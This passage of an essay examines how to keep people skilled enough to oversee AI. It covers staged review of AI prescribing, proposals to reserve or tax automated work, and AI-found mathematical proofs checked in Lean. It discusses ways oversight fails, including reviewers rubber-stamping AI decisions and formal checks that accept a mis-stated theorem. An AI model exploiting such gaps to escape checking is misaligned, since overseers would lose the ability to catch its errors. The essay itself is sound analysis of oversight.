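Instead of reserving a task for humans, a state could let AI do it and reduce human review as the number of patients grows. Utah already lets an AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. A state could also let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

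These stages are long enough to catch frequent mistakes. If the AI prescribes something unsuitable for one patient in 200, the chance that none of the first 100 patients receives a bad prescription is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the first stage could easily miss the problem. Over the first 500 patients, that chance falls to about 8%.

But this assumes that the doctor recognises every bad prescription. If the doctor notices only half of them, the chance of finding no errors in 500 patients rises to 0.9975⁵⁰⁰, or about 29%. A clean record would then be much weaker evidence that the AI was safe, and the state might relax its checks because the doctor had missed errors.

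Nothing in this arrangement keeps the reviewers skilled. Approving prescriptions gives them some practice, but a doctor who sees the AI's choice first may simply accept it. Doctors who also treat acne in their own clinics will get better practice there, at least until AI takes most of the routine cases. Borrowing two suggestions from Mitchell and colleagues, the state could have reviewers sometimes choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, and could plant unsuitable prescriptions in the weekly sample.

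Acne creams would be a fairly safe place to try this, since a patient who gets a rash can usually stop using the cream. A mistake in renewing a medicine for a chronic condition could do more harm before anyone noticed, so the skill of the people checking matters more there.

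## Economic proposals to favour or reserve human work

Illinois reserved only one task for people, but legal scholars, economists and one of Microsoft's founders have proposed much broader measures. These would change tax or liability law, steer research, or set aside as many as 40% of jobs for people, mostly to protect wages, bargaining power and meaningful work. Some would also keep people practising their skills, but hardly anyone designed them for that purpose.

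### Making sellers liable when AI replaces a professional

The first of the four rules in Pasquale's *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, is that AI and robots "should complement professionals, not replace them". He would protect jobs that are, or ought to be, fulfilling vocations, but machines could take over dangerous or degrading jobs, as long as the people who do them now receive fair pay and help moving to something else. He is happy for robots to cut meat but wary of robots running a day-care centre.

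One of Pasquale's reasons concerns oversight. Squitieri explains in *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review of his book, that Pasquale worries automation moves judgement from many local professionals to a few engineers, who must decide what counts as success in medicine or teaching. Doctors who work independently make different mistakes and can notice one another's. If every hospital uses the same software, a single error can reach all their patients, and there may be no doctor nearby who works differently enough to spot it.

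Pasquale's most specific legal tool is liability for accidents. In *The Price of Autonomy*, Pasquale (2024) proposes two standards for medical AI. If the AI assists a doctor, an injured patient who sues the seller must show that the seller was negligent, for instance by failing to keep its data up to date. If the AI replaces the doctor, strict liability applies, so the patient does not have to show fault, and the manufacturer, distributor and retailer may all have to pay.

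Prescription software could fall under either standard. If it warns a doctor that two pills may interact but lets the doctor ignore the warning, it is assisting. Software that blocks the prescription with no override has replaced the doctor's judgement, so strict liability applies. The seller could still seek lower damages by showing how well the AI performs compared with doctors, which would reveal information that companies often keep secret. Pasquale accepts that strict liability may be too harsh where doctors are scarce and the alternative to the machine may be no care at all.

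This rule puts a price on replacing people instead of forbidding it. Suppose an AI doctor injures one patient in 10,000 and the average compensation is $500,000. Liability then adds $50 to the cost of each patient. If the AI improves until it injures one in a million, liability adds only 50 cents. The rule is a sensible way to handle the AI's own mistakes, but it would not keep doctors skilled enough to take over when the AI is unavailable. The seller pays for injuries the AI causes, but might owe nothing if the system goes down and nobody still knows how to do its work.

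A seller could also avoid the stricter standard by adding an override button. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would then count as the software's supervisor and bear much of the liability. This liability gives the doctor a reason to check carefully, but it does not prevent the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Pasquale also proposes licensing. In the interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, by Pasquale and Vaheesan, he suggests turning home care and other undervalued work into professions, whose members would have more say over how employers use technology. He expects teachers to mediate pupils' use of educational AI, as doctors do patients' use of prescription drugs. He would also steer investment towards AI for health care and similar services, and away from systems that rank and punish people.

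Squitieri objects that the book gives little detail on who would enforce its rules and relies too heavily on federal agencies, when American states do much of the regulating of professions. A professional association could adopt the first rule voluntarily, but its members would then cost more than the machines that competitors could still use.

### Why imitation weakens bargaining power

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the study of customer-support agents, favours AI that assists people for a different reason. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that researchers and companies put too much effort into machines that imitate humans. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's.

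Pay depends partly on how hard a worker is to replace. Engineers whose knowledge is essential to a company's product can ask for more money and a say in decisions, because the company cannot own what is in their heads. Once software contains the same knowledge, the company can own it, copy it and sell it without the engineers' agreement. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but people whose labour nobody needed would be in a weak position to object if the owners of the machines stopped sharing. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap.

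He also thinks imitation creates less value. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had machines to do all their work, from herding sheep to making pots. They would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would still have been far below today's, because most of the value in a modern economy comes from goods and services that did not exist then.

His advice to researchers resembles the strict rule. He would replace the Turing test with benchmarks for systems that do what no human could do alone. But this is advice about what to invent, and he does not propose banning machines from human work or slowing technology down. He doubts that any official could define in advance which technologies assist people and which replace them, since most do some of both. He prefers broad incentives, such as taxing income from labour no more heavily than income from capital.

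The bargaining argument also shows a weakness in reserved jobs. Workers who are indispensable only because the law requires them would lose their bargaining power if the law changed. The railway firemen's national agreement, for example, protected most of their posts only until the arbitration of 1963.

### Five kinds of technology and three tools for a mechanic

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five types, only one of which clearly meets this definition.

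| Type | What it does | Example | Pro-worker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | Improves machines already in use | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automating | Takes over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen through the skin | Unclear |
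| New task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks | Yes |

A better cable stripper lets an electrician install more cable in a day. But if the price of installation falls faster than output rises, the electrician earns less, so it is unclear whether such tools help workers. A new task creates demand for people who can do it, and there are no existing experts to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks do not always go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work required more formal education than they had.

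Three imaginary tools for airliner mechanics illustrate the framework. These mechanics need specific training and usually federal certification, and their median pay in 2024 was $79,000.

The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through an inspection or repair. The worker is needed only until robots can see and handle things too, so airlines would stop paying for expertise. The Assistant works with a trained mechanic, who sends it photographs and test data. It suggests further tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics could tackle rarer faults, and new mechanics would become expert sooner, which would bring experienced mechanics more competition. The third tool, Liftoff, is the only one that is clearly pro-worker. It trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so the newcomers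 would not threaten anyone's wages.

The ranking changes if the aim is to keep people able to check aircraft repairs. The Assistant looks best, because trained mechanics would still work on real faults and learn from them. An airline that used the Automator would soon employ nobody who could tell when the Automator's instructions were wrong. Liftoff would move mechanics into another industry, where they would build new skills but no longer practise aircraft repair.

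How an employer uses a tool can matter as much as how the tool works. One AI assistant, tested with cleaners in the Pacific Northwest, guides them through each job and uses computer vision to confirm that they have finished it. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the two use much the same technology, but they consider only the cleaners' assistant potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to support independence. They admit that employers might profit more by using the assistant the way Amazon uses Flex. A regulator who had to approve one type and forbid the other would face the difficulty that Brynjolfsson predicted.

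### Why firms might automate too much

These economists say that "nothing, fundamentally" is wrong with automation. But they argue that several market failures lead companies to invest too little in tools that assist people.

Employers can profit from automation even when it leaves them and their workers worse off overall. Workers who are hard to replace can often earn more than they would elsewhere, and managers can recover that extra pay for shareholders by making those workers replaceable, even with a worse machine. Suppose a mechanic produces $100 worth of work an hour and earns $60, but could earn only $40 in another job. A machine produces $90 worth of work an hour and costs $45. The machine raises the firm's profit from $40 to $45 an hour, but the mechanic loses $20 an hour, so the firm and the mechanic together are $15 an hour worse off. Managers in conflict with a union may also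 automate to weaken it.

AI developers have their own reasons to favour automation. They build what employers want to buy, and the leading companies have organised their businesses around automation. Start-ups often depend on those companies as customers or hope to sell themselves to one. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, because much of the field treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal.

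The argument about replaceable workers has some evidence behind it, since firms do appear to target well-paid tasks for automation. For the broader claim that the market supplies too little assistive AI, the economists acknowledge that they have only anecdotes. They suggest nine directions for policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff.
2. Build up AI expertise in government.
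3. Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
4. Fund developers through competitions and prizes, and let the weaker ones fail.
5. Tax the hiring and training of workers at the same rate as equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
7. Give workers a say in how companies develop and use AI.
8. Strengthen people's rights over work that companies use to train AI.
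9. Loosen licensing rules, so that nurse practitioners with AI could do more of what doctors do.

None of these reserves a job for people. The ninth is also in tension with Pasquale's wish to extend professional status to more occupations. Oversight depends largely on whether a nurse who uses AI to diagnose patients can tell when the AI is wrong. A licensing exam that included cases without the AI could test for this ability while still allowing nurses the wider role.

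The case for assistance also depends on AI being unreliable. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that an automated system has to be almost flawless, whereas an assistant can make mistakes and still be useful to an expert. They thought AI was not ready at that time to automate most expert work. As AI becomes more reliable, an employer gains less by keeping the expert.

### Scarce expertise and labour-saving machines

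Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Under the definition, technology should give workers more expertise and also make expertise more valuable. But expertise earns high wages partly because few people have it, so it may be worth less as more people gain it. Universal schooling similarly took an advantage away from people who could already read, yet it is rarely considered bad for workers.

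Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They acknowledge that helping novices usually creates competition for somebody, rate such tools as unclear rather than harmful, and say that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. These points answer the charge of inconsistency, but governments still cannot easily use the definition to choose which tools to support. Gans would start by looking for something that the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution. He sees no obvious link between the nine policies and any such failure. Equal taxation seems an exception, because taxing one way of doing a job more heavily than another distorts an employer's choice.

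Experts' wages depend partly on how scarce their skills are, but oversight benefits when many people have those skills. A country where many people can diagnose a faulty engine can cope better when its machines fail than one with a few highly paid specialists. A tool that actually taught novices could lower experts' pay while improving oversight.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects the aim of steering technology away from replacing workers. Its *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* argues that living standards rise largely because old tasks come to need less labour. If fewer electricians can install the same amount of cable, the others can produce something else. Many jobs are also painful or dull, and the people who do them might be glad for machines to take over.

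Most displaced workers find new jobs. In the American survey that ITIF cites, about 66% of those who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and the share was 74.5% among those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who found full-time work earned at least as much as before. ITIF would fund retraining rather than restrict automation.

ITIF exaggerates when it calls the three economists "AI Luddites", since they support efficiency improvements and propose no ban on automation. Pasquale accepts ITIF's point about unpleasant work. The re-employment figures are encouraging, but about a third of these workers did not have a job. These workers could also move to work that machines could not yet do, which may be harder to find if AI can learn the new job as well.

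### Jobs set aside for people

Bill Gates fears exactly that, and his proposal comes much closer to a ban. In August 2026 he published an essay called *The turbulent AI era is here* (The National, 2026). He expects society to leave some work to people even when machines could do it, and calls this work "Human Reserved". He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to (Redmond Channel Partner, *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI*, 2026).

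Gates gives two reasons for reserving some work for humans. The first is that some work loses its value if a machine does it. His father died of Alzheimer's disease, and his carers understood what he needed even when he could not say it. The *Guest essay*, a shortened version of the original, adds the example of telling a patient about an incurable illness, which Gates writes that a robot could do but should not. The second reason is economic. A 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction cannot easily move to a job in elder care and find it fulfilling.

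In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates describes some jobs that people would do forever and others that the government would protect temporarily, for workers who cannot realistically change careers. He suggests that people are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service. In education and health care, he would let AI assist while people stayed in charge. Employers might also phase AI into some occupations over years or decades.

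Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs for humans at first, but could not get the figure any higher.

Neither temporary nor permanent protection would do much for oversight. The usual argument for human supervision is that AI makes mistakes, but Gates's reasons for reserving work for humans would apply even to a machine that made none. Temporary protection would let a skill die out if employers stopped taking trainees and waited for the last protected workers to retire. Permanent protection would preserve skills such as comforting a patient, but not the ability to check the AI that chose the medicine.

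Reserving care work for people also requires enough people to do it. American home-care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings in the occupation every year until 2034. Etzioni, a computer scientist who led the Allen Institute for AI, agrees that a person should deliver a terrible diagnosis. But he argues that if the law forbade machines to fill the gap in care, human carers would go to the families who could pay most. He would rather pay for more carers and let machines cover the hours when nobody is there. He has an interest in the answer because he serves on the board of a company that makes an AI companion for older people, but the shortage is real. Higher pay would attract more carers but would need funding.

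### Who decides, and what happens to trade

In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) says he does not yet know who should decide which jobs to reserve for people, what criteria to use, how to stop companies from using robots anyway, or how to handle trade between countries with different rules. He wants elected representatives, educators, health workers and local communities to settle these matters in public, with new national bodies to coordinate policy. He also proposes an international organisation that would borrow from nuclear inspection, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

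Countries may well make different choices. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Japan, which has too few young carers, might welcome robots in elder care while another country insisted on people. These differences cause little difficulty for care, because families cannot use daily care services in a distant country.

Work that crosses borders is harder to reserve. If one country requires people to prepare accounts at $40 each and another lets AI do it for $2, customers will send their accounts abroad. The first country could tax the imported service by $38, forbid it, or accept losing the work. A tax or ban would be harder to enforce than one on goods such as cloth, because customs officers would have trouble finding out whether a person or an AI prepared a spreadsheet that arrived by email. Foreign competition also undermined India's reservations for small firms.

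The jobs a country could most easily reserve are therefore those that people do in person, such as childcare, teaching and jury service. That may help explain why Axios found Gates stuck at 40%. An agreement among countries would let them reserve a wider range of jobs, but Redmond Channel Partner reports that Gates sees no credible global plan even for slowing AI down, although he would probably support one.

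### What a ban costs as AI gets cheaper

Suppose a person does a task for $40 and AI does it equally well for *c* dollars. Banning the AI then costs

40 − *c*

for every task. The ban costs $4 per task when *c* is $36 and $38 when *c* is $2. It is worth having only if human practice brings a benefit larger than that gap, and one that the employer would otherwise ignore, such as having someone who can take over in an emergency. If the AI also does the task better than a person, the gap is larger still.

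The first few hours of practice probably help most. Someone who has not done a job for a year may have forgotten basic steps, and a short session can bring many of them back. By the thirtieth hour in a month, they are mostly repeating what they already do well. An organisation also needs only enough skilled people to cope with a failure, so keeping the first ten in practice matters more than keeping the next hundred.

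An invented example shows what follows from this. A department has 1,000 identical tasks a month. The first one that a person does is worth $60 in preserved skill, and each later one is worth slightly less, so that the value of the *n*th task is about

60 × *e*^(−*n*/100)

The hundredth task is worth about $22 and the three-hundredth about $3. The department should give tasks to people until the next task is worth less than its cost, 40 − *c*.

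| Monthly result | AI costs $36 | AI costs $2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of skill preserved by a ban | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Cost of the ban | $4,000 | $38,000 |
| Net effect of the ban | $2,000 gain | $32,000 loss |
| Best number of tasks to keep for people | 271 | 46 |
| Net effect of keeping only those tasks | $4,500 gain | $460 gain |

When AI is only slightly cheaper than people, the ban is better than having no human practice, but a practice floor of 271 tasks does more than twice as well as the ban. When AI is much cheaper, the ban loses a lot of money, while a small floor still pays for itself. A strict rule would impose the full ban in both cases, because a person can do the task whatever the AI costs.

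The first hours of practice are not always the most valuable. A trainee surgeon with two hours of practice cannot take over an operation, and those hours may be worth nothing until many more follow. In such work, a minimum that gave everyone a little practice could cost money and leave nobody competent. The organisation would do better to give a few people enough practice to reach the necessary standard.

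A tax on AI has a different effect from a ban or a floor. If the government charges $5 per task, AI that cost $36 now costs $41, which is more than a person costs, so the department gives every task to people. If AI cost only $2, it is still cheaper than a person at $7, and the department gives people no tasks. Real tasks vary, so a tax would leave people with those where AI has the smallest cost advantage. This is cheaper than a general ban, but those tasks may not be the ones that prepare people for a failure.

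However, the tax raises money. If AI costs $2 and people keep 46 tasks, a $5 tax on each of the other 954 brings in $4,770 a month. The practice floor costs $1,748, so the tax could pay for it more than twice over.

### Taxing or slowing automation

American employers pay payroll tax on wages, but Gates points out that they can usually deduct the cost of a robot straight away. The top federal tax rate is also higher on income from work than on long-term capital gains, at 37% compared with 20% in 2021, according to Brynjolfsson.

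Taxing human work more heavily than AI can make automation profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a worker costs an employer $40, of which $10 is tax, and the worker values the remaining $30 of pay and the free time equally. An employer who replaces the worker with AI for $36 saves $4, but the government loses $10 in revenue, so the country is $6 worse off. If the AI costs $2, the employer saves $38 and the country is $28 better off, even after the lost revenue. Equal taxation would discourage the wasteful purchase without stopping the useful one. If the worker quickly found another taxed job, the loss in the first case would shrink or disappear.

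In a 2020 study, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on American labour was 25.5–33.5%, compared with about 10% on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the tax reform of 2017. In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4% and make a special tax on automation unnecessary. An automation tax helps if the government cannot make that larger change. An employer who is almost indifferent between a person and a machine gains little by automating, so discouraging automation in such cases preserves jobs with little loss of output.

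Gates would tax robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. He would design the tax to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education, and he thinks a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a token tax in Congress the same month, according to a *NY Times* item on TaxProf Blog.

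Etzioni supports the robot tax but opposes the token tax, because token use does not measure job losses. A class of pupils with an AI tutor may use a huge number of tokens without replacing anyone, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre may use few. People can also run AI on a laptop or a foreign server, where the tax cannot be collected.

Falling prices also make a tax on AI tokens hard to set. Etzioni notes that the cost of a given level of AI performance fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. A tax set as a percentage of the price would have raised far less per token by the end. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would have added 5% to the price at the start and about 1,400% at the end.

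Other formal models support temporary or modest measures. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots until the workers who trained for routine jobs and can no longer switch have retired. After that, the best tax is zero, because a permanent tax would draw young people into jobs that machines do better. This policy resembles Gates's temporary protection but uses a tax instead of a ban.

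Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi found a reason to slow automation even if the government does not care about redistribution. In their model, displaced workers need time to find new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on meanwhile. Firms automate for profits that arrive later and ignore this immediate hardship, so they automate too fast. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax on robots at only about 1–4% and found that it could fall as automation spread.

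All of these models measure effects on income and employment, but none includes the value of having people who can take over from a machine. Counting that value would justify a higher tax, but probably not one high enough by itself to keep people in practice. With AI at $2 a task, an employer would choose a person only if the tax exceeded $38, or 1,900% of the AI's price. A tax that high would keep AI out of all 1,000 tasks, though only 46 were worth reserving for people.

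## Mathematical proofs that no person had found

In most cases so far, people could already do the work, so a strict rule would have banned the machine. The rule would still allow AI to do work that nobody can do, which people can't check by doing it themselves. Mathematics is a good place to see how much this matters, because in autumn 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had spent years trying to prove.

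### A conjecture about quantum computers

One of them, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Most known dramatic speedups depend on a rare pattern in the input. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example, works by finding how often a sequence repeats. Random strings of bits almost never have such a pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

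They reduced this to a question about polynomials. Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is the startup whose research system found the proof. Its announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), explains the question with a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all the switches in the group are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The switches are the bits of the string, and the reading is the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. If the computer looks at the string *T* times, *d* is at most 2*T*.

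The influence of a switch is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings of the switches. PSI gives an example with four switches, where each *x* is 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off:

reading = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

Flipping switch 4 always moves the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of switch 3 is 0.01. Switch 1 moves the reading by 0.2, but only when switch 2 is on, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.02. Switch 2 has the same influence.

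The conjecture is that, however many switches there are, at least one always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the reading. If so, a dial with a small *d* whose reading varies a lot must have at least one switch that matters. The limit on *d* is essential because the result of a majority vote among thousands of switches varies a lot but rarely depends on any one of them.

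If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one on most strings. It reads the most influential bit, works out how the dial behaves with that bit fixed, and repeats this until the reading hardly varies. Turturean (2026), in the paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that the seventh power of *v*/*d* is enough. The ordinary computer then needs at most

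(4*T*)⁸ / (*ε*¹⁴*δ*⁸)

looks, where *ε* is the error it may make and *δ* is the share of strings on which it may fail. With *T* = 1 and both of the others at 10%, that is about 6.6 × 10²⁶ looks, so nobody would use this as a practical method. The result matters because the number grows as a power of *T* and not exponentially. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, it rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already doubted and has no effect on Shor's algorithm.

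### How Lean checked the proof

The conjecture had been open since 2008, and the best general bounds on influence shrank exponentially as *d* grew. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof. Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear", but it contained a fatal mistake and Keller and Klein withdrew it.

PSI's system used many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. Some searched the literature or proposed ideas, while others tested the ideas or supervised the work. The system wrote its first complete proof on the third day of the run. That proof gave the 22nd power of *v*/*d*, which the system later improved to the 11th and then the seventh.

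Each version also passed a check in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language in which people or machines can write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms and earlier steps. It therefore rejects any proof with a gap, even a plausible one that a human referee might let pass. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

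This check is much stronger than the one in Gan and Gan's model, where even the best checker misses some errors. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and programmers have written separate kernels that can recheck the same proof. Mathematicians could also wait if Lean stopped working for a week.

Lean guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that it means what mathematicians intended. A small slip can make the statement worthless. For example, the conjecture requires one fixed power of *v*/*d* that works for every dial. If the formal statement allowed a different power for each dial, it would be trivially true. Whenever a dial's reading varies, at least one switch has some influence, and because *v*/*d* is less than 1, a high enough power of it is smaller than that influence. Lean would accept a short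 proof of this altered statement, even if the file were labelled "Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture".

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Someone who read one line per second, day and night, would need 201 days to finish it. Confirming what it proves takes far less work. A reader needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

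Turturean reports a formal proof in Lean of the theorem about polynomials, but the link from polynomials to quantum computers comes from older papers that people checked in the ordinary way. Jim Halverson, who helped lead the work at PSI, audited the proof, and Phiala Shanahan commented on the formal version.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, shows why a theorem's exact statement matters. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, with a Lean version, that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and putting it into Lean took another 17, according to a post of the same title by Willison (2026). The theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as the official prize problem permits, but a reader who saw only the headline might assume that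 the fluid breaks down on its own. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster separately proved breakdown without an outside force in November.

A Lean check also can't show who deserves credit for a proof. Buckmaster had put drafts of related work into OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the company had trained its model on them. Willison quotes him as writing that he got no answer about training. OpenAI denies that his prompts could have influenced the model.

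### How experts came to understand it

Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan were well prepared to read PSI's proof because in August 2026 they had proved a special case of what the conjecture predicts. Their result covered quantum computers that query their input in a set number of batches, making all the queries in a batch at once. PSI shared its proof with them, and they worked through it with some help from Anthropic's public models. They then published a simpler version in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter argument but a weaker bound.

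Their version depends on giving every switch a weight, so that flipping any group of switches changes the reading by at most the group's total weight. The weights can depend on how the switches are set. Earlier researchers had shown that for a dial of degree *d*, the weights never need to add up to more than a constant times *d*².

The new part is an inequality for dials that read only 0 or 1. If the total weights are low for enough of the settings that give 1 and enough of those that give 0, some switch must have a large influence. To cover other dials, the proof uses only whether the reading is above a threshold, then averages the results over a range of thresholds.

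Blanc and colleagues think that even a simpler form of this inequality was unknown before. They also worked out how it relates to an older plan for proving the conjecture, and showed that part of that plan is false. None of this was necessary for Lean to accept the theorem, but it shows mathematicians where else they might use the idea. Another paper, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), soon reached the same result by a different method.

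Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because Lean had accepted it and human experts had understood it. Those experts could follow it because their own failed attempts at the problem had trained them. Aaronson reports that some researchers and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the conjecture.

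He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years. If so, the work was not beyond human ability, and a strict rule might have forbidden automating it. Nobody can tell from a problem being unsolved whether people are unable to solve it or just haven't yet.

### Physics answers and drug trials

Most fields have nothing like Lean. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), theoretical physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which a world expert could do in about a day. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could search the web, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33.

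The AI's score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the specialists' own. The specialists then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected these, the AI's answers were right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts who re-graded leading physics benchmarks found broken evaluations.

The specialists discovered their mistakes because the AI's answers differed from theirs. If an expert and the AI had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had the same reason to check it. Chandra and colleagues also graded only the final answers. These were hard to guess, but an agent could in principle have reached the right number by a faulty argument. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two questions that left some conventions unspecified. A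 badly worded question can cause problems in physics, as a badly worded formal statement can in Lean, but in physics no kernel checks the rest of the work.

A strict rule would ban AI from these calculations because experts can do them. But an expert can check one by repeating it in about a day, whereas nobody could have checked a proof of the conjecture that way, because no person had found one.

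Researchers check new drugs differently. In a typical large clinical trial, they randomly assign patients to receive the drug or an alternative and compare the outcomes. This works equally well whether a chemist or an AI designed the drug, and the researchers don't have to know why the drug works. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without understanding how these drugs put people to sleep.

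Trials are slow, though, and they can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people on the drug has a 74% chance of including no cases. People must also choose the right thing to measure. In colonoscopy, researchers mostly count the adenomas that doctors find, while patients care about whether they get cancer.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

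Even a perfect check on the answers would not satisfy many mathematicians. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Mathematicians used to spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will announce results too quickly for this to happen and the "human transmission chain" will break.

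They also point out that supervisors often choose problems for the skills students will develop by working on them. This is a difficulty for the strict rule, which would protect only tasks that people can do. Mathematicians also learn from attempting problems they can't solve. If AI takes over those problems, people could lose that practice even though AI hasn't replaced anyone who could solve them.

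The declaration contains no measurements of skill, and it is probably too early for any. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an example from his own life in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed but discovered a rule about the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials at school. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not accept that understanding is every mathematician's main goal, because some want above all to solve problems and see understanding as the means.

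The website Proofs and Prompts published *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood. He gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thinks computer-verified machine proofs simply give mathematicians more tools. In the other, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding, but blames universities and journals for rewarding people by the number of papers they publish. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry their field's basic ideas in their heads, but expects AI to benefit economics enormously.

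Nguyen is right that people can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof if they understand its statement. But if too few people learn a field deeply, it will be harder to find anyone who can spot a wrong definition or judge which results are worth building on. The four experts' explanation of PSI's proof is encouraging evidence that mathematicians can still understand the ideas in a machine's proof. They learned the subject before machines could do it, however, so their success doesn't show how well the next generation will manage.

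### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers some evidence on what happens to people after machines surpass them. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more new moves, and their new moves were better than those tried before.

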